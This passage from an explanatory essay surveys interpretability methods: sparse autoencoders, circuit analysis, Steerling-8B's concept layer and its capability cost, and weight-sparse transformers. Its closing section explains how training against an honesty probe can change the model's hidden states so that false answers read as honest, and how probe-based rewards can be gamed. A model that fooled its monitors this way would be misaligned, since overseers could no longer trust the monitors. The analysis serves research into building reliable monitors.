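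In amnesic probing, researchers remove what the probe can read and check whether the model's behaviour changes. If the probe reads only the second number, this test correctly shows that capital letters don't matter. But if the probe has learned the mixed direction, removing that direction also removes part of the answer, and the test wrongly indicates that capital letters matter. Madsen and colleagues accept that methods like this one prevent some false discoveries, but they argue that a gap remains between information being present and the model using it. The example supports their argument, at least where two properties tend to occur together.

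### Sparse autoencoders against random ones

A sparse autoencoder has a stricter task than a probe, because it must rebuild the whole hidden state from a few features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues asked how much of an autoencoder's success depends on learning the right features. For comparison, they built one version with a random encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and another with a random decoder, which holds the features' directions. Training could not change these random parts. A third version, the soft-frozen decoder, allowed only small adjustments to the random directions.

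The researchers then replaced the model's hidden states with each autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. The two frozen versions did modestly worse than fully trained autoencoders. The soft-frozen version closely matched standard ReLU autoencoders and sometimes beat them. When the researchers predicted properties of a text from five features at a time, the frozen versions were only 3–8% behind. Madsen and colleagues add that the random baselines matched trained autoencoders on causal editing, which tests whether changing features changes the model's behaviour as intended.

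These results are less surprising than they sound, because a large set of random measurements preserves much of the information in a hidden state, and among thousands of random features a few will correlate with almost any property. Half of each frozen autoencoder could also still be trained. Trained features did better on some measures, so the results don't show that they are meaningless. But the results do mean that accurate reconstruction and successful probing are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the units the model computes with. The causal editing result matters more for attribution, because researchers usually answer this criticism with interventions.

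### Two circuits, one behaviour

Even if the features were correct, we would still need to know how they fit together. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would settle its value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues ask whether mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to work out a model's internal algorithms, is identifiable in this sense. Madsen and colleagues cite the paper for the conclusion that post-hoc attributions are not identifiable, so the same evidence can fit more than one attribution.

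A small invented network shows the difficulty. Its output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is present. It contains two routes, and it outputs 1 if their sum is at least 0.5:

route 1 = (A or B) − (A and B)

route 2 = (A without B) + (B without A)

| A | B | Route 1 | Route 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
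| 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |

If a researcher deletes route 2, the network still gives the right output every time. She may conclude that the network detects whether any input is present and then excludes the case where both are. A colleague who deletes route 1 also finds no change, and concludes that the network detects two separate cases. Each has found a circuit that reproduces all the behaviour, and both circuits have two units, so we can't choose between them by size. Tigges and colleagues used a similar standard when they looked for the smallest circuit that kept 80% of a model's performance.

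Changing one unit at a time reveals more. When both inputs are present, silencing the unit for "A and B" raises route 1 to 1 and changes the output from 0 to 1, which would not happen if the network used only route 2. When A is present alone, silencing the unit for "A or B" would switch off the output if the network used only route 1, but route 2 keeps it on. Each single-route explanation therefore makes a false prediction, and someone who tested enough units would discover both routes. In a model with millions of features, researchers can test only a small fraction of the possible changes, and several explanations may fit all the results.

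### How far interventions answer the critics

Defenders of post-hoc methods can accept most of this and still rely on interventions, because an explanation can yield correct predictions without being the only possible one. Replacing Texas features with California ones led Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer "Sacramento", and that result would stand even if another graph were also acceptable.

If random features can edit behaviour as well as trained ones, an experimenter should repeat each edit with features from a random autoencoder, chosen by the same procedure and applied at a similar strength. If these also produce "Sacramento", the original edit is only weak evidence that the trained feature is a unit of the model. A clear difference would be good evidence that it is. The comparison requires training the baseline autoencoder, but this takes much less compute than training a new language model.

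Madsen and colleagues don't claim that post-hoc methods always fail. Their complaint is that ordinary training gives no guarantee of success.

How much that matters depends on how the attribution is used. A researcher studying one surprising answer can test the explanation directly, so they don't need a guarantee. A company that wants to attach an explanation to every answer can't run experiments on each one, so it needs a method that works without being checked every time. The case for built-in interpretability is therefore much stronger for the company.

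### What the exact sum guarantees

Steerling-8B has such a guarantee, but only for the step from concepts to logits. The guarantee follows from arithmetic, so it would hold even if the concepts were meaningless.

Suppose a hidden state is (3, 1) and a token's list W(y) is (1, 1), so the logit is 4. One concept layer splits the state into a concept, (2, 0), and a remainder, (1, 1). The concept contributes 2, and removing it leaves a logit of 2. A different concept layer splits the same state into a concept, (0, −4), and a remainder, (3, 5). This concept contributes −4, and removing it leaves a logit of 8. Both attributions exactly predict the effect of removing the concept, although one concept supports the token and the other opposes it.

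So passing the faithfulness test at this point doesn't show that the concepts are the right ones. The concept layer needs a random baseline as much as a sparse autoencoder does. There is reason to expect Steerling-8B to beat that baseline, because its training ties concepts to labelled text and randomly deletes parts of the remainder. Replacing the learned directions with random ones and retraining the rest of the layer would show how much those two training steps help.

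The guarantee doesn't extend to the concepts' activations, which a small network computes from the hidden state much as a probe would. Suppose the concept for election law has an activation of 0.8 and adds 1.5 to the logit of "ballot". The transformer may have recognised the topic from the user's question and so become more likely to write "ballot". Or it may have selected "ballot" for another reason, such as a memorised phrase, and the small network may have detected election law from that choice. The attribution is 1.5 in both cases, but the topic is a reason for the word only in the first.

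Some concepts never became active when Madsen and colleagues steered the pretrained model. The logit divided exactly for those concepts too, so the exactness of the last step guarantees little about the earlier steps.

### When "sports" also means gender

A built-in concept can also encode more than its description covers, a problem known as concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes information about gender. The attribution would correctly predict the effect of changing the concept, but the label "sports" would be incomplete.

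Suppose the "sports" concept adds 0.4 to the logit of "he" and subtracts 0.2 from the logit of "she". Removing the concept would reduce the model's preference for "he" over "she" by 0.6, as the attribution predicts. But an auditor checking whether gender had affected a text about an athlete would see only "sports" in the attribution, and could reasonably conclude that gender had no effect.

Leakage can enter through the concept's activation. The language loss rewards anything that helps to predict words, so training may make the activation of "sports" slightly higher in texts about men. For part of training, Madsen and colleagues replaced the predicted activation with the correct label, which limits leakage because a label of 1 or 0 can't carry extra information. In a test on smaller models, they kept using labels half the time in one run and phased them out completely in another. A language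 model rated how well the words each concept promoted matched its name, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was about 3.7 in the run that kept labels and 2.6 in the run that phased them out. The finished Steerling-8B, however, predicts every activation itself.

Correct labels can't prevent leakage through the concept's direction. If the training texts about sport mention men more often than women, a direction that helps to predict those texts will tend to favour "he". The independence loss doesn't prevent this either, because it never compares known concepts with one another. It compares them as a group with the unknown concepts and, from mid-training onwards, with the remainder. Even if a developer removed a concept for gender, "sports" could still carry some information about gender.

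A direct test would use pairs of sports passages that differ only in the athlete's gender. If the activation of "sports" changed between the passages in a pair, or its direction consistently favoured "he" over "she", the label would be incomplete. The metrics that Madsen and colleagues report for the model do not test this.

### Do people recognise the concepts?

Madsen and colleagues did test whether people would agree with the names in Atlas, since a language model could have given a fluent label to a meaningless group of texts. The researchers chose 100 concepts from across the library's subject areas and listed the words most characteristic of text labelled with each one, using a ratio called lift:

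lift of a word = frequency in text with the concept ÷ frequency in all text

If "ballot" makes up 0.2% of the words in texts about elections and 0.001% of all words, its lift is 200. Nine people who saw only these lists of words named each list and rated how clearly its words formed a single concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses, found the words incoherent or noisy in 17%, and gave borderline ratings in the rest.

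Eight people then rated how well several candidate names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts. They didn't know who or what had written each name, and nobody rated a name they had written themselves.

| Origin of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person in the study | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

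The test is well designed because the wrong names show that the raters did not simply approve of anything plausible. In direct comparisons, the Atlas name beat a human one 62% of the time. Its lead was smallest for the lists that people found least coherent, which suggests the names depend on real patterns in the text. But the human names were not a very demanding standard, since the people who wrote them might have known little about some of the technical subjects.

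The study covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the library. A more serious limitation for attribution is that the words came from the labelled corpus, and Steerling-8B played no part in choosing them. The study therefore supports the claim that Atlas gives sensible names to groups of text, but it doesn't show whether the model's "ballot counting" concept is active on those texts or promotes words like "ballot".

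### The model's own scores

Four metrics address that question. Madsen and colleagues measured them after each stage of training:

| Metric | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Average share of logit magnitude from known and unknown concepts | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
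| Average share from the remainder | 14.9% | 12.4% | 10.7% |
| Match between concepts and the words they promote, from 1 to 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The concept loss measures how well the model detects the labelled concepts in new text. Even a model that detects them poorly can have a low loss, because the loss is an average over all 33,732 known concepts and nearly all of them are absent from any given chunk. In the held-out test of Atlas, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each chunk. If that rate is typical, a program that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0023. The published loss is 0.002, which has too few decimal places to show how far the model improves on that baseline. The AUC that Guide Labs reports is much better evidence of detection.

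The independence loss is also hard to interpret because it depends on the size of the known and unknown parts as well as on how closely they vary together. Doubling both parts would multiply the loss by 16 without changing their correlation. The loss may therefore have increased after instruction tuning because the two sets of concepts overlap more, as Madsen and colleagues suppose, or partly because the values in the known and unknown parts grew.

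The shares of the logit come closest to measuring how much the attribution explains, but Madsen and colleagues publish only one combined figure for known and unknown concepts. The Atlas descriptions could therefore cover most of a typical prediction or only a small part of it. The developer could show which by publishing the two shares separately.

Even when the concepts account for a high share of each logit, the remainder can determine the output. Suppose the known concepts add 4 to the logits of both "Austin" and "Houston", and the unknown concepts add 5 to both. The remainder adds 1 to "Austin" and subtracts 1 from "Houston". The logits are then 10 and 8, and the concepts account for 90% of the magnitude in each case. But "Austin" has the higher logit entirely because of the remainder. A better metric would divide up the difference between the leading candidates' logits.

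Of the four scores, the one for matching words is the closest to a test of labels inside the model. The researchers find the tokens that a concept's direction promotes most, and Mistral, the language model that named the concepts, rates how well they fit the name. The average rating is 3.77, where 3 means that the tokens partly represent the concept and 4 means that they mostly do. This is encouraging, but unlike the human study, this test has no wrong names for comparison.

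Madsen and colleagues stress that no training objective directly rewards this match, so a good score would mean the design produced it without being trained to. That is true of pretraining, but during the steering phases of mid-training they trained each added concept to raise the probability of its characteristic words, so the later scores partly reflect that training. The score barely rose, so that training can't explain most of the score.

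They also claim that all four metrics improve as models receive more training compute, which would be important if it held for much larger models. The trend appeared in their small models, both diffusion and left-to-right. They then used the small diffusion models to predict Steerling-8B's scores. A curve based on compute alone predicted an independence loss of 2.16, so the actual loss of 1.55 was better than expected, and they emphasise this comparison. Another curve, based on model size and training data separately, fitted the small models better but predicted a loss of 0.62, and the actual loss was two and a half times that. The predictions for the other metrics were much closer, but the trend for independence is too uncertain to extrapolate.

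Guide Labs measured all of this on its own model with its own labels. The weights are public, so other researchers can run the comparisons with random directions and the tests for leakage without the company's help.

### From an attribution to a claim

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications. The model recommends refusing one, and the applicant asks whether her postcode was the reason. Each kind of attribution would justify a different answer.

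| Evidence | What the bank could say | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Masking the postcode changes the recommendation | The recommendation depended on the postcode, given the rest of the application | What the model inferred from the postcode |
| A probe reads the applicant's ethnicity from the hidden states | The information was present | Whether it had any effect |
| A sparse autoencoder feature labelled "poor area" is active | The application resembles other texts that activate the feature | Whether the feature is a unit of the model, and whether it affected the output |
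| Replacing that feature with one for a wealthy area reverses the recommendation, and random features do not | The feature can affect this recommendation | Whether the label is complete, and whether other routes matter |
| Steerling-8B's concept for poverty adds 1.2 to the logit of "refuse" | Removing the concept at the last step would lower that logit by 1.2 | Why the concept was active, and whether it also encodes ethnicity |
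| A search returns similar refusals from the training data | The model's training included such cases | Whether they caused this refusal |

Changing the prompt is the simplest experiment and probably the most useful one for this applicant, because it changes the fact she asked about. Internal attributions are useful when the bank wants to know what the postcode stood for. Steerling-8B would supply a named candidate immediately, whereas with an ordinary model someone would first have to find and label a feature. With either model, the bank would then need to change the applicant's apparent wealth and ethnicity separately and run the model again.

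## What does built-in transparency cost in capability?

Madsen and colleagues report that the concept layer in Steerling-8B reduces capability slightly, and that the reduction does not grow with scale. Interpretability researchers have long worried that transparency and capability conflict. A constraint on a model's internals rules out some ways of computing an answer, and if larger models rely more on those ways, the constraint would reduce capability most in the most capable models. Such a conflict would matter to a bank, for example, that needs both a named reason for every decision and a model that assesses loans well.

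### Comparing models at equal compute

Measuring the cost means training models with and without the layer on the same amount of compute. Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For an ordinary language model, roughly,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A fixed budget can pay for a large model trained on little text or a small model trained on a lot. Both extremes waste compute, and the best size lies somewhere between them. At each budget, Madsen and colleagues trained four to six sizes of model, fitted a parabola to their losses, and took its lowest point as the best loss the budget could buy. They did this at four budgets for each design and then fitted

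best loss = a × compute^α

The exponent α is negative because more compute lowers the loss. The formula plots as a straight line with slope α on logarithmic axes. If the concept layer raises the loss by the same percentage at every compute budget, the lines with and without it are parallel. If that percentage grows with the budget, the line for the concept models is shallower.

| Family | Exponent α | Effect of ten times the compute on the best loss |
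|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | 12.9% lower |
| Left-to-right with concept layer | −0.070 | 14.9% lower |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11.5% lower |
| Diffusion with concept layer | −0.072 | 15.3% lower |

In both pairs, the exponents indicate that the concept models improve faster than the ordinary ones, by more than the margins of error, so the gap shrinks as compute increases. Taken literally, this would mean that concept models eventually overtake ordinary ones. Madsen and colleagues' June summary of the work instead describes the lines as parallel, with a small constant gap.

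Madsen and colleagues don't take the concept models' rapid improvement with size at face value. Every model in the sweep uses the same list of concepts, so the concept layer accounts for about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The layer holds the small models back most, which makes the larger ones look like a bigger improvement. This explanation is reasonable, but it also weakens the conclusion, because the layer's shrinking share of the parameters could hide any loss of capability that grows with scale.

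The comparison also covers a narrower range than the three orders of magnitude of compute that Madsen and colleagues report for their sweep. The budgets they list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP for ordinary models and from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP for concept models, so the two ranges overlap by only one order of magnitude. The sweep shows no sign of a penalty that grows with compute, but it could easily have missed one.

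With the layer, a developer should also increase the size of a left-to-right model faster as compute grows. With ten times the compute, the best model is 3.4 times as large without the layer and 4.2 times as large with it. The exponent for model size rises by 0.09, which Madsen and colleagues call small, although elsewhere in the paper they call a shift of 0.11 substantial.

### Forecasting the 8-billion-parameter model

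To predict Steerling-8B's loss from the small models, Madsen and colleagues used a formula that separates model size from data:

loss = floor + A / parameters^p + B / tokens^q

The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and the fit estimates it along with A, B, p and q. Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² FLOP to train, about 250 times the largest budget in the sweep. The formula predicted a loss of 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72, an error of 0.11 nats (the unit of a loss based on natural logarithms). The model therefore gave the correct token about 10% less probability than predicted, on a geometric average. Extending a straight line on logarithmic scales would have missed by 0.47 nats.

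This is a good forecast for such a large jump in model size, especially as Steerling-8B used a different data mixture and masking schedule from the small models. A developer could use the method to plan a larger concept model. But the method compares concept models only with each other, so the forecast would have been just as accurate if the layer greatly reduced capability at every size.

The fitted floors are much less trustworthy. For left-to-right models, the floor is 1.86 without the layer and 1.19 with it, which would mean that concept models ultimately predict text far better. But the margins of error are wide enough to overlap, and the small models' inflated losses probably distort this estimate too.

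The evidence that interpretability improves with scale comes from the same small models. Compute alone explained 49% to 75% of the variation in the four metrics, while model size and training data as separate variables explained 62% to 94%. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and at separating known concepts from unknown ones. More training data mainly improved the match between concepts and the words they promote. A developer with a fixed budget therefore can't maximize all four metrics at once.

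Training the same model for longer also did not reliably help. The independence loss, which measures overlap between known and unknown concepts, rose sharply in the final third of Steerling-8B's pretraining. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to heavy masking combined with a reduced use of correct labels, and say the problem did not appear in their small tests.

### The part of the layer that keeps it cheap

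Madsen and colleagues decided to keep the remainder because of a test on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Without the remainder, the model's loss was higher almost from the start and stayed higher. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most likely of four endings for a short passage, its accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the remainder. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance.

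The small loss in capability therefore applies to a design that lets the model route information around its concepts. Madsen and colleagues were also unsure how the loss from removing the remainder would compound at larger scale, which is the question in dispute.

Guide Labs reported in February that removing the remainder from the finished Steerling-8B had little effect on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible, because a model may need the remainder while it learns and depend on it less afterwards, particularly if training randomly deleted parts of it. The Guide Labs result can't show that a model trained without a remainder would have learned as much.

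### Steerling-8B against other open models

Madsen and colleagues compared the model, before instruction tuning, with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks test mathematics, and the others test common sense, science and general knowledge.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average of all seven | Average of the five others | Average of the two in mathematics |
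|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 61.8 | 26.2 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 64.0 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 64.3 | 11.7 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 66.1 | 50.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 76.9 | 43.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | 70.4 | 35.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 71.1 | 32.4 |

Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the other six models' average of 57.8, but it used between a sixteenth and a half as much compute as they did. That is a respectable result for a company's first model at this size, and it shows that a model with a concept layer can be useful.

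The comparison with LLaMA2 and DeepSeek does not show how much the layer reduces capability, because the models differ in many other ways. Steerling-8B beats those two models overall only because of its mathematics scores, and its lead in mathematics comes from its training data. Its score on the school-level problems of GSM8K was 14.0%, about the same as theirs, before mid-training added mathematical text, and 44.4% afterwards. An ordinary model given the same extra text might have gained as much or more.

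Other differences, unrelated to the concept layer, lowered Steerling-8B's scores. Its pretraining data contained little mathematics or code. Its masking schedule had looked slightly better in small tests but became too aggressive in the full run, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak before mid-training restored it.

LLaDA is the closest match to Steerling-8B, since it is also a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. It beats Steerling-8B by 10 points with about the same budget as LLaMA2, although Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling-8B outperforms models with comparable budgets. The two models are level on HellaSwag, and Steerling-8B is ahead on two other tests. LLaDA's lead comes mostly from general knowledge and mathematics, which again suggests differences in data.

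The scores for the other models also come mainly from their developers' reports, and testing procedures vary. OLMo 2 scores 79.8 on one science test where every other model scores between 45.9 and 53.2. This gap may partly reflect how OLMo 2's developers ran the test.

After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on six benchmarks, about 26% below the 45.4 average of five comparable models. This gap is wider than the earlier "within 10%", but the benchmarks were different, so it doesn't prove that tuning harmed the model.

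Comparing Steerling-8B with a second 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the same data and schedule but without a concept layer, would resolve much of the uncertainty about how the layer affects capability. Pretraining Steerling-8B took about 21 days on 320 A100 graphics processors, or roughly 161,000 processor-hours, and the second model would need nearly as many.

### Parameters and labels

The layer's 4% share of the parameters is a small overhead. Madsen and colleagues expect it to fall below 1% in frontier models, because the layer grows in proportion to the length of the hidden state, while the rest of the model grows with the square of that length and with the number of layers.

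That forecast assumes the same list of concepts. Each known concept needs two vectors as long as the hidden state, one for detecting the concept and one for its direction. Steerling-8B's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so its 33,732 known concepts use about 276 million parameters. A million known concepts would use about 8.2 billion, as many as the whole model has now. Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts, so they would have to compress these vectors, as they already do for the unknown concepts. In a small test, that compression left capability unchanged but cut the concepts' share of the logit from about 90% to 80%.

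The compute figures in the sweep cover only the training of the language model, not the labelling of the corpus. Madsen and colleagues used Mistral, a model with 24 billion parameters, to write the tags behind the list of concepts. They chose it for reliability over raw ability, because formatting errors in 1% of its answers would have spoiled nearly half a million chunks. They also wrote separate tagging schemes for different kinds of text, such as mathematics and code. The smaller labelling model then had to read well over a trillion tokens.

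Labelling the training text need not take much compute. Processing a token takes a model about a third of the compute of training on it, so a labelling model a tenth the size of the main model would add roughly 3% to the training compute. The lasting burden is that the labels cover only one corpus and one list of concepts. New training text must be labelled before use, and adding a concept later requires new labels and further training.

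### Transformers with most weights at zero

A concept layer explains only the last step of a prediction. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the whole computation readable. They trained transformers at OpenAI in which almost every weight is zero. A weight is a parameter that connects one number inside the model to another. In an ordinary, or dense, model, nearly all weights are nonzero, so each neuron interacts with the entire hidden state. Each neuron in a sparse model has few enough connections for a person to follow.

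The model learns to predict the next token, as usual. After each update, the training program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a dense model and keeps fewer weights as training proceeds through the first half. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The method also allows only about a quarter of the values at each point in the computation to be active.

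The models learned from Python code, and the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on/off switch. A node here is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the hidden state. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value. An algorithm then sets the switches to minimise

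task loss + penalty × number of nodes left on

A switch has no useful gradient, so the algorithm uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The researchers then look for the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit made the model do badly at the task, so the rest of the model could not adequately replace it.

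The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit therefore shows why the head attends to the opening mark, which an attribution graph with frozen attention cannot show.

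Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability. An explanation is much better supported when it predicts an unfamiliar mistake, even in another model, than when it only fits known behaviour.

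These are favourable cases, however. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and interpreting each by hand took about a day. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, which the researchers doubt anyone could trace without already knowing the task. On harder tasks, concepts remain spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

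### A hundred to a thousand times the compute

For a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, so scale helps here as it did with the concept layer. However, Gao and colleagues have struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

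Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Much of the difference arises because current hardware is inefficient when nonzero weights are scattered. An H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI, performs up to about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. Scattered weights leave much of the faster units' capacity unused. Better software could reduce the extra compute, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised chips could not eliminate it, because sending individual weights to where they are needed takes extra wiring. They conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

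If the lower figure of 100 applied to a model like Steerling-8B, pretraining on the same 320 processors would take almost six years. That calculation extrapolates far from a result on small code models, but it shows why nobody would accept such a long training time for a commercial model.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", small networks that translate hidden states between the two models before each attention and feed-forward step. They trained for accurate translation and for good next-token prediction when either model takes over from the other partway through.

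In one test, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's value for the type of mark and sent the change across a bridge to the dense model, which then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The researchers call both experiments, which used four-layer models, preliminary. They suggest giving a frontier model a sparse counterpart that covers only one important area, such as deception.

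A follow-up from July, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of circuits. It tests an automated method on one of the sparse code models, on a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and on the small dense model Pythia-70m. The method could individually explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, far more than in the dense ones. Counting the zero weights as explained would inflate this result. If 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, a method could score 99.9% without explaining any of the others.

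The value of built-in transparency depends partly on how readable ordinary models already are. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in dense models have one main job, weight sparsity sacrifices a lot of capability to make neurons only a little easier to understand. It would still make the connections between them easier to follow.

### Larger models, longer reasoning and reinforcement learning

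Based on their scaling laws, Madsen and colleagues believe a frontier-grade interpretable model is feasible. Their largest model has 8 billion parameters, and several of its problems appeared only in the full training run, so a much larger model could bring new problems. Gao and colleagues hope to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

A small loss of accuracy could matter more in long reasoning. Suppose an ordinary model gets each step right 99% of the time and a concept model 98.5%. If one wrong step spoils the answer, the ordinary model solves 37% of 100-step problems and the concept model 22%. Real models can notice and correct their mistakes, so the difference might be smaller, but it would barely show up on short benchmarks. Steerling-8B was trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, slightly shorter than the average chain of thought in *Thought Anchors*,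 and most of the sparse models handle only 256 tokens.

Guide Labs has not yet reported training Steerling-8B with reinforcement learning. Its training ended with supervised fine-tuning, and even that nearly doubled the independence loss. Reinforcement learning might push more of the prediction into the remainder, or developers might have to give up some reward to prevent this. Madsen and colleagues suggest rewarding a model for the concepts it uses to decide as well as for what it writes, which would put the concept layer's readings under direct training pressure.

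## What happens to a probe when training rewards the model by it?

Optimising a model against a monitor can make the monitor unreliable. The risk depends on what training can change, and therefore on where the probe's score enters training. Nanda compares backpropagating through a probe with using its score as a reward. The reward can come from a probe on the model being trained, or from a probe on a frozen copy of the original model, run on the text the trained model wrote.

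### What each arrangement lets training change

Suppose the developer wants a probe for honesty to give high scores. The average score can rise because the model writes different texts, or because the same texts get different scores. The gradient of the average score has a part for each:

gradient = average of [score × ∇ log P(text)] + average of [∇ score of that text]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest answers score 0.8 on the probe, false ones score 0.2, and the model writes each half the time, so the average is 0.5. If the model becomes honest 90% of the time, the average rises to 0.74. If it still writes false answers half the time but its hidden states change so that those also score 0.8, the average rises to 0.8, a larger gain with no increase in honesty.

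Backpropagating through the probe provides a gradient for changing the score of a fixed text, so the score can improve while the text stays the same. Ordinary reinforcement learning omits this gradient because it treats the reward as a constant, and only makes high-scoring texts more probable. But the same parameters produce both the text and the hidden states, so these updates can also shift the probe's readings, and later rewards will depend on the shifted readings.

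When the probe runs on a frozen copy of the model, a given text always gets the same score, so training can raise the average score only by changing what the model writes. The model may learn to write what the developer wanted, or something else that also scores highly. Any learned reward has this weakness. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes the usual premise that raising a proxy reward also raises the true reward if the proxy is good enough.

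### When a probe's reward cancels out

A reward based on a probe can also have no effect on average. Suppose the developer rewards each token according to the probe's reading at the position from which the model predicts it. The model computes that hidden state before it picks the token, so every candidate token would earn the same reward, r. The expected update is then

sum over tokens of P(token) × r × ∇ log P(token)

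Since P × ∇ log P equals ∇P, this simplifies to

r × sum of ∇P(token) = r × ∇(sum of P(token)) = r × ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so training can't raise all of them at once.

For example, let "Austin" have a probability of 0.7 and "Houston" 0.3. If the logit of "Austin" rises slightly, the log-probability of "Austin" rises at a rate of 0.3 and that of "Houston" falls at a rate of 0.7. With a reward of 5 for either word, the expected update to that logit is

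0.7 × 5 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 5 × 0.7 = 1.05 − 1.05 = 0

This result holds only if the reading comes before the token it rewards and the token gets no credit for anything that happens later. The model must also sample from its current probabilities, and no gradient may pass through the probe. Even then, the result holds only on average. A single sampled token still moves the parameters, so the reward adds noise.

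Most reinforcement learning breaks the condition about later credit, because it gives each token credit for the rewards that follow, or one reward for the whole answer. The probe's reading at token 10 then counts towards tokens 1 to 9, which helped to produce it. Suppose the next reading is 5 after "Austin" and 1 after "Houston", and training credits the reading to the word that preceded it. The expected update becomes

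0.7 × 5 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.84

so "Austin" becomes more probable. Training now favours words that lead to good readings, but it still has no gradient for changing the reading of a fixed text. This supports Nanda's view that using a probe as a reward is less worrying than putting it in the loss. It gives no protection against words that lead to misleading readings.

### Features as Rewards

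The fullest test of the frozen copy so far comes from Goodfire. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, February 2026) used it to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, to produce fewer hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact.

Hallucinations are hard to train against because someone has to check every claim. Prasad and colleagues paid for that checking in advance. They had Gemma answer about 21,000 prompts that call for long factual answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out about 5 million checkable claims and looked them up on the web. It found no support for 23% of them. The researchers then trained four probes to imitate Gemini's judgements from Gemma's hidden states:

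| Probe | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Localisation | Which tokens belong to the same claim |
| Classification | Whether the claim is a hallucination |
| Correction | Whether a proposed correction fixes the claim |
| Retraction | Whether a proposed retraction withdraws the right claim |

During training, the model writes an answer and the frozen copy reads it. The localisation probe marks the claims, and the classification probe flags any claim with at least a 70% chance of being false. A separate prompt then tells the model that a grader has flagged the claim in a student's work, and asks the model to maintain, correct or retract it. In one case, the model had credited Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles. It added "actually, let me check that" and changed the number to seven.

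The reward comes mainly from the correction or retraction probe, which also reads the frozen copy. The original model acts as an additional judge. Illegible responses earn −0.2, and responses that are too vague or that maintain the claim earn nothing. Retractions are easier than corrections, so the researchers capped the reward for retractions at 0.65 and adjusted it during training to aim for three corrections to every two retractions. The model still learned to retract first. Of the false claims that the probes had caught, it successfully retracted 50% and corrected fewer than 3% after 60 steps. After 360 steps, at the end of training, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

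### What the 58% includes

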